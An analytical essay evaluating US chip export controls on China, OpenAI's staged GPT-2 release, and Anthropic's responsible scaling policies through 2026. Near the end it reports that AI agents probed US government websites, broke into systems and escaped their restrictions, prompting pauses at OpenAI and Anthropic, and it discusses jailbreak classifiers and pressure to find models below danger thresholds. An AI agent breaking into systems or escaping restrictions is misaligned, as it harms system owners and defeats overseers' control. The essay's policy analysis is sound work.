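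A month later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued that the case for loosening the controls depends on how fast AI will advance. If AI that far surpasses people is a few years away and needs the best chips, a short delay for China could be decisive. If progress has flattened, the controls mostly drive customers away from American companies. The commentary judged that progress had stalled, and rapid advances later in 2026 have undercut that premise. The failed forecast doesn't refute the conditional argument, and whether the forecast was reasonable depends on how strong the evidence for a plateau looked in February.

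Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By then, Washington had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee data in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200's chip family in the quarter to 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

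On 16 November the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without explaining why.

Huang has long considered the controls a failure because, he says, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to nothing, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he also argues restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China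 powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Nvidia earns money from Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so each man's position fits his company's interests.

The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026) is a purer case of judging by results. It says "the results are in" because Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. To judge the export controls by that growth, a critic needs to know how much Huawei would have sold if its customers had been free to buy from Nvidia and SMIC had been free to buy from ASML. Without that estimate, the growth is like the rise from 100 to 110 in the earlier example with no comparison firms.

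### Chipmaking tools and chips

Evaluators disagree less when they assess each type of restricted item separately. In a July 2025 assessment in AI Frontiers, Miller finds that restricting tools had a large effect. In Miller's counterfactual, SMIC buys its first EUV machine in 2019 and then many more, Beijing adds subsidies, and SMIC becomes the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. With the controls in place, Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to testimony by the US commerce secretary, whereas China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. Huawei's largest supplier had been a shell company that illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

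The direction of this effect is hard to doubt, but its size is less certain because estimating it takes a chain of guesses. If SMIC had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, its chance of completing all four would be only 41%. Owning the machines does not guarantee success either, since Samsung and Intel both have them and Miller expects that SMIC would have overtaken both companies. In 2026, the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis reported that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that its share of usable chips is about a third as high. Some of that gap would probably exist even without the controls.

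The effect on tools is also partly due to the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines to China, which predates the October 2022 rule. The rule added other tools, and the barrier widened as Japan and the Netherlands followed. A test of whether the 2022 rule worked would compare what happened with a world in which SMIC still had no EUV machines, and the difference would be much smaller than in a comparison with a world without any controls.

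### Building models and serving them

The controls on chips have had less visible effect. Miller concludes that they have not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models, which scored close to American ones on standard tests in 2025. Chatham House argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail because developers can now improve models through better algorithms and design. But similar scores do not show that the controls had no effect. Chinese models might have overtaken American ones without them, which is CSIS's point about DeepSeek.

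Several evaluators look for the controls' effect in deployment, which means running a finished model for large numbers of users. DeepSeek halted new sign-ups after R1 became popular. The Asia Society reports that another Chinese developer, Zhipu, capped new subscriptions to its coding product at 20% of their former daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. The Asia Society argues that serving a model to the world takes far more chips than building it, and that access to H200 chips would relieve this shortage.

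This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. According to CSIS, OpenAI also limited the use of one of its models in early 2025 because it lacked chips, even though export controls did not restrict its purchases. An evaluator would need to show that Chinese companies ran short more often than American ones with similar growth in demand. Poor management may also explain part of the shortage. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, often in data centres that state-owned companies run badly. He suggests the controls may have caused some of this waste by leading state companies to see AI chips as politically important, but he calls the evidence for this weak.

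### Delay now, independence later

Critics' most serious charge is that the controls delayed China by a few years but will permanently end the US hold on the Chinese market. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, reports that Chinese suppliers had less than 15% of China's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

Defenders of the controls answer that Beijing wanted chip self-sufficiency long before they were imposed. China has funded its chip industry through a national investment fund since 2014, and self-sufficiency was part of its industrial plans by 2015. FDD and the Asia Society conclude that the controls did not create the drive. They are right about its origin, but the controls could still have accelerated it. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from growth that was already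 under way. Useful evidence would include a break in the trend after October 2022 and a way to distinguish the effect of the controls from Beijing's other reasons for spending more.

A rising domestic share is poor evidence in any case, because the controls raise it by arithmetic. Suppose Chinese companies would have had 100 units of AI computing power without controls, and that the controls cut imports sharply while encouraging local production:

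| | Imported | Made in China | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| With controls | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |

Chinese production is 50% larger and its share has tripled, yet Chinese companies have half as much computing power. Critics can cite the share in the last column, and defenders can cite the computing power in the column before it. In the long run, the critics would be right if Chinese production eventually grew by more than the lost imports, but nobody can observe that yet. In the short run, the defenders have the stronger case, at least while Chinese companies still rent and smuggle American chips.

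### What share prices can measure

Firm-level studies have produced the most precise figures, though for a different question. In a 2024 paper, Matteo Crosignani of the New York Fed and three co-authors studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relations with Chinese customers, including those outside the controls. The paper found no sign that suppliers replaced these customers by moving supply chains home or to friendly countries. The affected suppliers lost $130 billion of market value.

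The Internet Governance Project cites Federal Reserve estimates that the affected American companies lost $158 billion, an average of $1 billion each, and the targeted Chinese companies $18 billion. It adds that the American companies' revenue fell by 8.9% and their workforce by 7.3%, and concludes that the controls cost American companies more than Chinese ones.

These figures are not enough to judge the chip controls. They cover export controls since 2010, most of which had nothing to do with AI. They also measure lost market value, which leaves out targets without listed shares, including Huawei, the most important one. The US government imposed the controls for security reasons, and share prices do not measure security. Nvidia may also be a special case, since CSIS points out that it has been able to sell every chip TSMC could make for it since 2022, so chips withheld from China went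 to other buyers, mostly American. Investors' first reactions can also mislead, as when Nvidia recovered most of the $600 billion in market value it had lost because of DeepSeek's release.

These estimates are still the best evidence of one cost that officials should have weighed. A supplier that drops even its unrestricted Chinese customers loses business that the rules allowed.

### What distorts the estimates

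Stockpiling makes early effects look too small. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first rule, and RAND suggests that this may explain some of DeepSeek's efficiency. Delays in Washington gave other companies time to stockpile too. Reports that the government planned to ban exports of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, appeared in July 2024, but the ban came in December. An evaluator who compares Chinese companies just before and just after such a rule will see little change and miss the shortage that follows when the stock runs out.

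Smuggling makes it hard even to count the chips. In one recent fiscal year Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to Singapore but shipped only 2% there, so trade and sales statistics can place chips in the wrong country. After earlier denials, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were bringing computers with restricted chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Researchers have also begun to look for evidence of restricted chips in the models themselves. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If this method proves reliable, it would be a good example of process tracing, since it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

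Counting only chips inside China would exaggerate the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that ByteDance was working with a Malaysian company on a project with about 36,000 Blackwell chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports an Institute for Progress forecast, made before the November rule, that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

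Algorithmic progress can hide the effect of export controls. At the pace RAND reports, a Chinese developer whose chip supply fell by half could still build a better model a year later, and a before-and-after comparison would show an improvement.

Since 2025, Beijing's own restrictions have also kept American chips out of China. If Washington had dropped all its limits on the H200, many of the chips might still have been stuck in Hong Kong. American policy is therefore not the only cause of the scarcity in that period, unless the controls made Beijing wary of American chips. In that case the scarcity is an indirect effect of the controls, and Washington did not want that effect in 2026.

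### A flawed rule and a flawed idea

The 2022 rule was based on the idea that access to chips would limit how fast China could advance in AI. Officials had good evidence for this at the time, so the case for it does not depend on every developer's later demand for chips. But the rule contained a mistake that a critic can identify without mentioning DeepSeek. Officials saw that a chip over one limit and under the other would be legal, and they relied on an untested assumption about how long Nvidia would take to make one. A limit on processing power alone would have covered the H800, though it would also have restricted more ordinary commercial chips.

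The delay in correcting the mistake is harder to defend. But the evidence that officials already knew of the mistake comes mostly from people who spoke to CSIS in 2025, after it had become notorious, and they may remember seeing it sooner or more clearly than they did. Memos from the winter of 2022 would settle whether officials knew of it then.

Restricting chipmaking tools, including EUV machines before 2022, slowed Chinese chip production a great deal. Restricting chips raised Chinese companies' costs and probably limited how many users they could serve, but had little visible effect on the quality of their models up to mid-2025. If Liang's estimate of the handicap is about right, the chip restrictions delayed model training by perhaps a year. It is unknown whether faster Chinese self-sufficiency will outweigh these effects.

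Defenders of the controls can explain each disappointment as a fault in the rule. They blame the H800 on the thresholds, the chips that Huawei obtained from TSMC on weak oversight, and the stockpiled memory on a slow announcement. These explanations are reasonable, and a better-drafted rule did close each gap. But regulators took 12 months to deal with the H800 and about three years to act on rented chips. If companies find new gaps about as fast as officials close old ones, leaks are part of the policy, and an evaluator should compare leaky controls with no controls. The idea would be more deeply flawed if Chatham House were right that chips no longer limit progress. Chinese companies still pay smugglers and foreign companies that rent out chips, which is evidence against that claim.

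Whether to keep the controls depends mostly on how valuable further delay would be. A year's delay matters a great deal if AI is about to transform military and economic power, and much less if the gains come from spreading ordinary models through the economy. The Asia Society would keep the controls and require technology that verifies where exported chips are, and Chatham House would add limits on who may use advanced models through the cloud. Both proposals directly address ways around the controls, so they are easier to justify than lowering the performance limits again.

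The November 2026 rule may allow a better estimate than any so far. Some Chinese developers depended heavily on rented chips abroad, while Zhipu built a recent model on Huawei's. If the rule works, developers that relied on rented chips should fall behind those using Huawei's. Researchers could publish their plan for comparing the two groups before the results arrive. They would have to account for companies that lose their rented chips competing for Huawei's, which will tighten Zhipu's supply too and make the gap between the groups understate the rule's effect.

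## Accounts by the people behind the idea: GPT-2 and responsible scaling policies

Much of what outsiders know about how the US government handled the H800 comes from former officials who described it years later. The people behind two other adopted ideas, the staged release of GPT-2 and responsible scaling policies, have published longer accounts under their own names. These are valuable because they contain actor information, such as which options the decision makers rejected, what they feared and what they did not say publicly at the time.

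Insiders also have reasons to describe their own work favourably. Suppose they defend a policy 90% of the time if it worked and 70% of the time if it didn't. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the policy worked should rise only to 56% after a defence, but should fall to 25% after an admission of failure, because an admission is three times as likely if the policy failed. Admissions aren't always candid, though, since someone promoting a replacement gains by finding fault with the old policy.

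Most policies have several aims, and an insider can choose which to recall. If a policy has three aims and each independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The insider may then sincerely remember that one as the main aim, much as people in Fischhoff's work remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were. The best check on such memories is a document written before the outcome. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, all published their reasons at the time.

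### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 continues whatever text a person gives it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to generate convincing misinformation, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from that summer. Nolan (2025) writes in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger and some suspected a publicity stunt.

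The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released three smaller versions first:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | How credible people found its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that OpenAI reported with the last release. In an earlier Cornell result, which OpenAI included in its August progress report, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure measures a person working with GPT-2 rather than the model alone. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

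In the same report, OpenAI warned that software could not reliably spot machine-written text. Existing detectors were right a little over 90% of the time, and OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%. The gap matters because most text is genuine. Suppose 1% of articles are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. Only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. If the detector caught 99.9% and flagged only 0.1% of the genuine ones, the share would be 91%.

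Holding the model back did not stop others from replicating it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated it that month. But some developers copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face, which hosts and builds AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington each released their own systems in stages. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use changed its mind.

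In November OpenAI released the full model. One of its partners, a research centre on terrorism, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on chosen texts) to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

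Others had released larger models since August, so holding back GPT-2 protected the public less than before. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give future developers a test case of a complete staged release. Judging the decision only by misuse leaves out this aim. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation, uses the GPT-2 release as a case study of how AI researchers have tried new ways of sharing risky work in a field where open sharing is routine.

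OpenAI also defended the last step by pointing out that the full model was only slightly more convincing than the one already available, with a rise of 0.19 points. But the rise from the May model to the November one was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. If a developer compares each new model only with the latest one in circulation, small increases can add up to a large one.

### What Clark and Brundage remember

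Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on GPT-2 in the essay "GPT2, Five Years On" (Clark, 2024, in *Import AI 375*). He describes himself and his former colleagues as wild-eyed technologists who had made very confident claims. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes the central passage. Clark thinks that well-founded forecasts of AI risk will come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He calls it a big problem to justify present policy with such forecasts.

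Clark concluded from this that governments should be given power only with extreme caution, because they rarely give it back. He had come to disagree with proposals to license AI developers, but he still supported a 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society.

His essay carries more weight than a defence would have because it is an admission. But he admits to bad timing, and a forecaster can make a good decision and still get the timing wrong. His warning about power applies to licensing, not to the staged release, which gave governments no new authority and ended after nine months, as planned. Licensing would bind the company he now works for, so his change of mind about it is not a statement against his own interest.

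OpenAI gave a different account in its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*. According to Nolan, the company presented its treatment of GPT-2 as an example of excessive caution. It attributed the caution to a belief that AI as capable as people would arrive in a sudden leap, which would make it sensible to practice with weaker systems. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about the release and rejected this account. He wrote that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap, and that releasing the model in steps and sharing the lessons "was 100% consistent" with the company's current approach.

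OpenAI was defending its own practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared, and Brundage was defending work he had helped to do. The 2019 reports mostly support Brundage, because they predict gradual change. OpenAI wrote in August that the problems of large models would grow over time, and in November that misuse would become more likely as the models' text became more reliable and coherent. The reports are less informative about what every employee believed in February, and some employees may have been thinking about a leap.

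Brundage was more worried about the lesson OpenAI would take from its own account. He thought the account set up a burden of proof under which the company would keep releasing models until somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If so, OpenAI would be setting the standard for much more capable models based on one harmless result, which is weak evidence about their risks.

### Why so little misuse appeared

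GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, which would explain the lack of observed misuse. Anyone could use the full model after November 2019, and six years after the announcement OpenAI still saw no reason to regret releasing it. Nolan points out that its longer outputs often became gibberish. The evidence is incomplete because the poor detectors that worried OpenAI would have missed some machine-written spam. But a large propaganda campaign would probably have left other traces, such as accounts, payments or boasts.

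Brundage's account supports another explanation, that the delay helped. He says many security experts thanked OpenAI for its caution. The delay gave researchers time to study propaganda and detection before the full model was available, but not enough to solve the problem, since OpenAI's own detector was still only about 95% accurate in November. Skilled groups could build the model themselves by August, so the delay mostly affected people who couldn't, some of whom may have been spammers. Still, a nine-month delay can't explain why little happened in the following years, unless it led to better defences or habits.

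Clark's essay suggests that OpenAI feared the right harms but expected them from the wrong model. That could be true even if GPT-2 was harmless, and it doesn't show that the delay was a mistake, because in February 2019 nobody knew which model would be the first dangerous one. Suppose that waiting nine months did 1 unit of harm, serious misuse would have done 100, and a staged release would have prevented half of that harm. Waiting was worthwhile if the chance of serious misuse was above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. Critics who thought the danger absurd would have put the chance lower, and OpenAI's staff presumably put it higher. Their judgement would be much easier to assess if they had published an estimate.

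All three explanations predict little sign of GPT-2 misuse in 2019, so OpenAI's failure to find any that year is not evidence for one over the others. There was also little sign of misuse in the years that followed, which is evidence against a large benefit from the delay. Events since then mostly involve other models.

Those events have nevertheless changed people's opinion of the release. By 2024, Willison remarked that training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20, which makes the original worry look comical. But that price reflects computing in 2024 and isn't evidence of what OpenAI should have feared in 2019. By 2026, developers were routinely restricting their strongest models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a rollout that began with a limited set of organisations, and Axios reported that the company would reserve the model's full hacking abilities for a small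 group of testers.

These restrictions make the 2019 release look farsighted, but Astra's hacking ability doesn't make GPT-2 any more dangerous in retrospect. The restrictions do support OpenAI's other aim of giving developers a test case. The staged release deserves credit only if developers in 2026 learned something from it that they would not have worked out anyway. Limiting access to a dangerous product is a familiar idea, so the credit should probably be small unless former staff or internal documents show a direct influence.

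### What the first scaling policies promised

Responsible scaling policies are better documented. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out the idea on 26 September 2023, when the organisation was still called ARC Evals. A developer would name the dangerous abilities it could not yet handle, test for them, and say what protection each would require.

METR hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop if dangerous abilities appeared and otherwise continue. METR also expected the policies to show companies which safeguards to work on first and to give governments tested practices to base regulation on. After feedback from readers in October 2023, it edited its page on the policies to make clear that they were not a substitute for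 regulation.

METR thought a good policy had to make clear whether the developer was prepared to pause if it could not improve its protections quickly. METR also foresaw that cautious companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and it suggested a clause for this case. In some scenarios, a developer could continue if it believed other companies' work posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

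Anthropic had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, with advice from ARC Evals. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. It placed its existing models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate itself. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to secure the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, against criminals and terrorists.

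The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that could become relevant within a year or two. This was a good forecast, since the company activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, 20 months later.

Anthropic's exception for competitors was narrower than METR's. Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards a global catastrophe that AI could help stop, but only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it rejected the argument OpenAI had used for the last step of GPT-2's release. Anthropic wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do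 so.

### Version 3.0 and Karnofsky's account

Anthropic replaced this approach on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the company dropped its commitment to pause and kept its existing safeguards. Some of its former promises about future safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

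The new policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The reports assess the overall danger of its models and explain why it went ahead with them. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. For instance, if it had developed an exceptionally capable model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead.

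Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published his own account the same day. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and begun pushing for the change a month later. In his account, the policies had three goals:

- to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because failing to meet a public standard would be embarrassing
- to try out practices that regulators could later require
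- to build agreement about AI's dangers and what to do about them

He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. He opposes committing a company in advance to slowing down alone when others won't, though he accepts that pausing alone could be the right choice in some future circumstances.

He credits the policy with strengthening Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. He thinks its effect on security was mixed and its effect on preparations for more dangerous models was bad. The policy's next level seemed to require protection against state hacking programmes, which he thinks Anthropic could have achieved in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down almost as much. Declaring that a model had reached that level would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He says he felt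 enormous pressure to conclude that models were below it, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky also says that, "in hindsight", he and his colleagues overestimated how much the world would learn from tests about AI's dangers and how willing politicians would be to act. They also underestimated how long a company might be unable to show whether a risk was low or high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It then spent more than nine months looking for compelling evidence that the risk was high and still had none, even after running a randomised trial.

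### Was the pause a core goal?

The METR text directly supports two of Karnofsky's three goals, since METR wrote about helping companies set priorities and practising for regulation. Its support for the third is weaker. METR did want people with very different views to agree, but on rules for when development should stop, and knowing more about risk was part of that plan rather than a separate achievement.

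His claim about pauses is half right. METR did not expect voluntary action to be enough, and it allowed an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. Careful readers of that passage should not have concluded that every signatory would stop regardless of what its rivals did. But METR also made readiness to pause one of the five components of a good policy, and its argument that cautious readers should support the idea depended on development halting when tests revealed danger. The threat of a pause also made the safeguards urgent.

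The claim is harder to sustain for Anthropic's own policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, the company wrote that it was adopting its rules unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps their most notable aspect. It had planned its finances around a possible pause and allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic then and may be accurately describing what he and METR wanted, but his memory of the idea is not a record of what the company promised.

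Later versions widened the exception for competitors. Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started from a high standard and allowed exceptions, while version 3.0 starts from a lower standard and becomes stricter only if competitors do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. By 2024 Anthropic was arguing that the risk it added would be small if others were reckless, the kind of argument it had rejected in 2023.

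Anthropic followed METR's advice against rushed or opaque policy revisions, spending about a year on this one and explaining it publicly. But it had expected most updates to be incremental, and removing the pause wasn't. An earlier revision drew less attention. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that stolen weights mattered little to the dangers in question. That may be correct, but Anthropic should expect suspicion for changing the standard in the same month it had to meet it.

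### Who understood the promise as binding

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Habryka's memory of private conversations has the same weaknesses as Karnofsky's memory of his goals. But Habryka can also point to a written exchange from the time. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment.

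Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic could never move them. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so his statement can be read that way. With that meaning, though, it would have been of little use to the critic, who wanted to know what Anthropic would do. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression that its commitment was binding.

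Critics of Anthropic's broken promise often agree with the decision to break it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and should never have been published, and that Anthropic was right to drop it but should still be held to account. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it. These views are consistent, because breaking a promise can be the right decision even when making it was a mistake. But outsiders now have less reason to believe Anthropic's next promise, even if it meets every goal in its Roadmap.

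Williams and Freund are the most useful check on both sides because neither wrote the policy. They disliked the change at first but viewed it more favorably as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they noticed that the old exceptions made every commitment conditional in principle. They compare three options Anthropic had: keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because a company hoping to use the exception would have an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk.

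Their argument is stronger as a reason to drop a promise that nobody intended to honour than as a defence of everything that replaced it. They point out that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable danger will not cause the alarm that a pause would have. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. And they argue that if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

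### Which failures people could have foreseen

METR foresaw the problem of competitors in 2023 and suggested a remedy. Anthropic had that warning when it wrote a much narrower exception, so a critic can fault the choice without hindsight. One argument for the narrow exception at the time was that a wide one would have given the company an easy excuse and made its policy a weaker example to others. But having chosen it, Anthropic should have told people how likely it was to keep a promise that its competitors had not made.

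METR also wrote in 2023 that the science of testing was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warnings without constant false alarms. Anthropic's first policy depended heavily on such tests. It required one each time effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model that narrowly avoided one alarm could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the danger point. In October 2024 Anthropic reasonably dropped the sixfold figure because the science could not support such a precise margin.

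METR did not describe the long period in which Anthropic could prove neither safety nor danger. Karnofsky's account is most valuable on this point because he reports an experience that outsiders could not have had. Anyone designing a similar policy should now decide in advance what a company must do when the evidence is inconclusive. It would be unfair to judge those who missed this in 2023 as severely as anyone who repeats the mistake.

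Karnofsky writes that he already thought it infeasible to protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He assumed companies would object to targets they couldn't meet, and thought it worth starting from agreement that the protection was desirable. The problem therefore didn't surprise him, and someone who knew of it could still have supported the policy as a bet on slower progress or on regulation. But Anthropic's readers would have judged the promise differently if they had known that one of the idea's designers expected part of it to be impossible on a short timeline.

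The pressure to find models safe was also predictable, because the conflict of interest was already visible in the first policy, in September 2023. If a test set off an alarm and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause and then decide for itself whether the test had been too sensitive. If it decided so, it could write new tests and resume once the board approved the update. Boards and staff can resist that pressure, and Karnofsky believes they did.

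### What the policy added

Karnofsky's most detailed evidence concerns the jailbreak defences. Anthropic used classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. He writes that researchers prioritised this work largely because the policy required it. Making it effective then took cooperation from people who ran the product, dealt with customers and worked with other companies that sold access to the models. The policy gave them a common goal and an official who could hold them to it. Researchers who use process tracing look for intermediate steps like these.

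Without the policy, Anthropic would still have employed many people who worried about biological weapons. It had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks before adopting the policy. It would surely have built some defence, though perhaps a later and weaker one. Researchers could estimate the policy's effect by comparing how well models from developers with and without such commitments resisted jailbreaks, although most leading companies now have a policy of some kind. Karnofsky himself is unsure that the result justified the effort.

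He thinks most of the pressure came from having a public goal with the leadership's support, not from the threat to stop training. If he is right, the new Roadmap should work almost as well as the old policy. He designed the Roadmap, so he has an obvious reason to believe this. Anthropic built its jailbreak defences while the threat was still in force, so we can't tell from their success which of the two caused it. The company's record on goals it set after February 2026 will be better evidence, particularly for goals that turn out to be expensive.

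Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, which they describe as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The spread is hard to explain, though, because governments were already moving in the same direction. Anthropic mentioned emerging British, European and American proposals in its first policy, and the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. Other developers would probably have published something without Anthropic's example, but that example may have settled the form. This matters because legislators found an existing kind of document they could require.

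They mostly required the document. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to demanding specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses under defined conditions. METR's hope that companies would provide practice for regulators has therefore been met for testing and reporting, but so far not for the response it thought should follow.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and holding its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider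 pause at OpenAI, after the company's agents had probed American government websites.

These events weaken any claim that competition makes voluntary pauses impossible. Karnofsky, however, only doubted that a company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. Weeks of partial suspension are much shorter than the years he thought state-proof security might take. Most of the pauses also followed incidents in which AI agents had already broken into systems or escaped their restrictions, whereas the 2023 policies were supposed to stop development before harm occurred.

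One case was closer to the original plan. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of hacking ability, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. The company was responding to a capability, on inconclusive evidence and under intense competition. This suggests that a commitment like "if we can't rule this out, we stop until the controls are ready" can work when the controls are weeks away. It doesn't show what a company would do if they were years away, the difficulty that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

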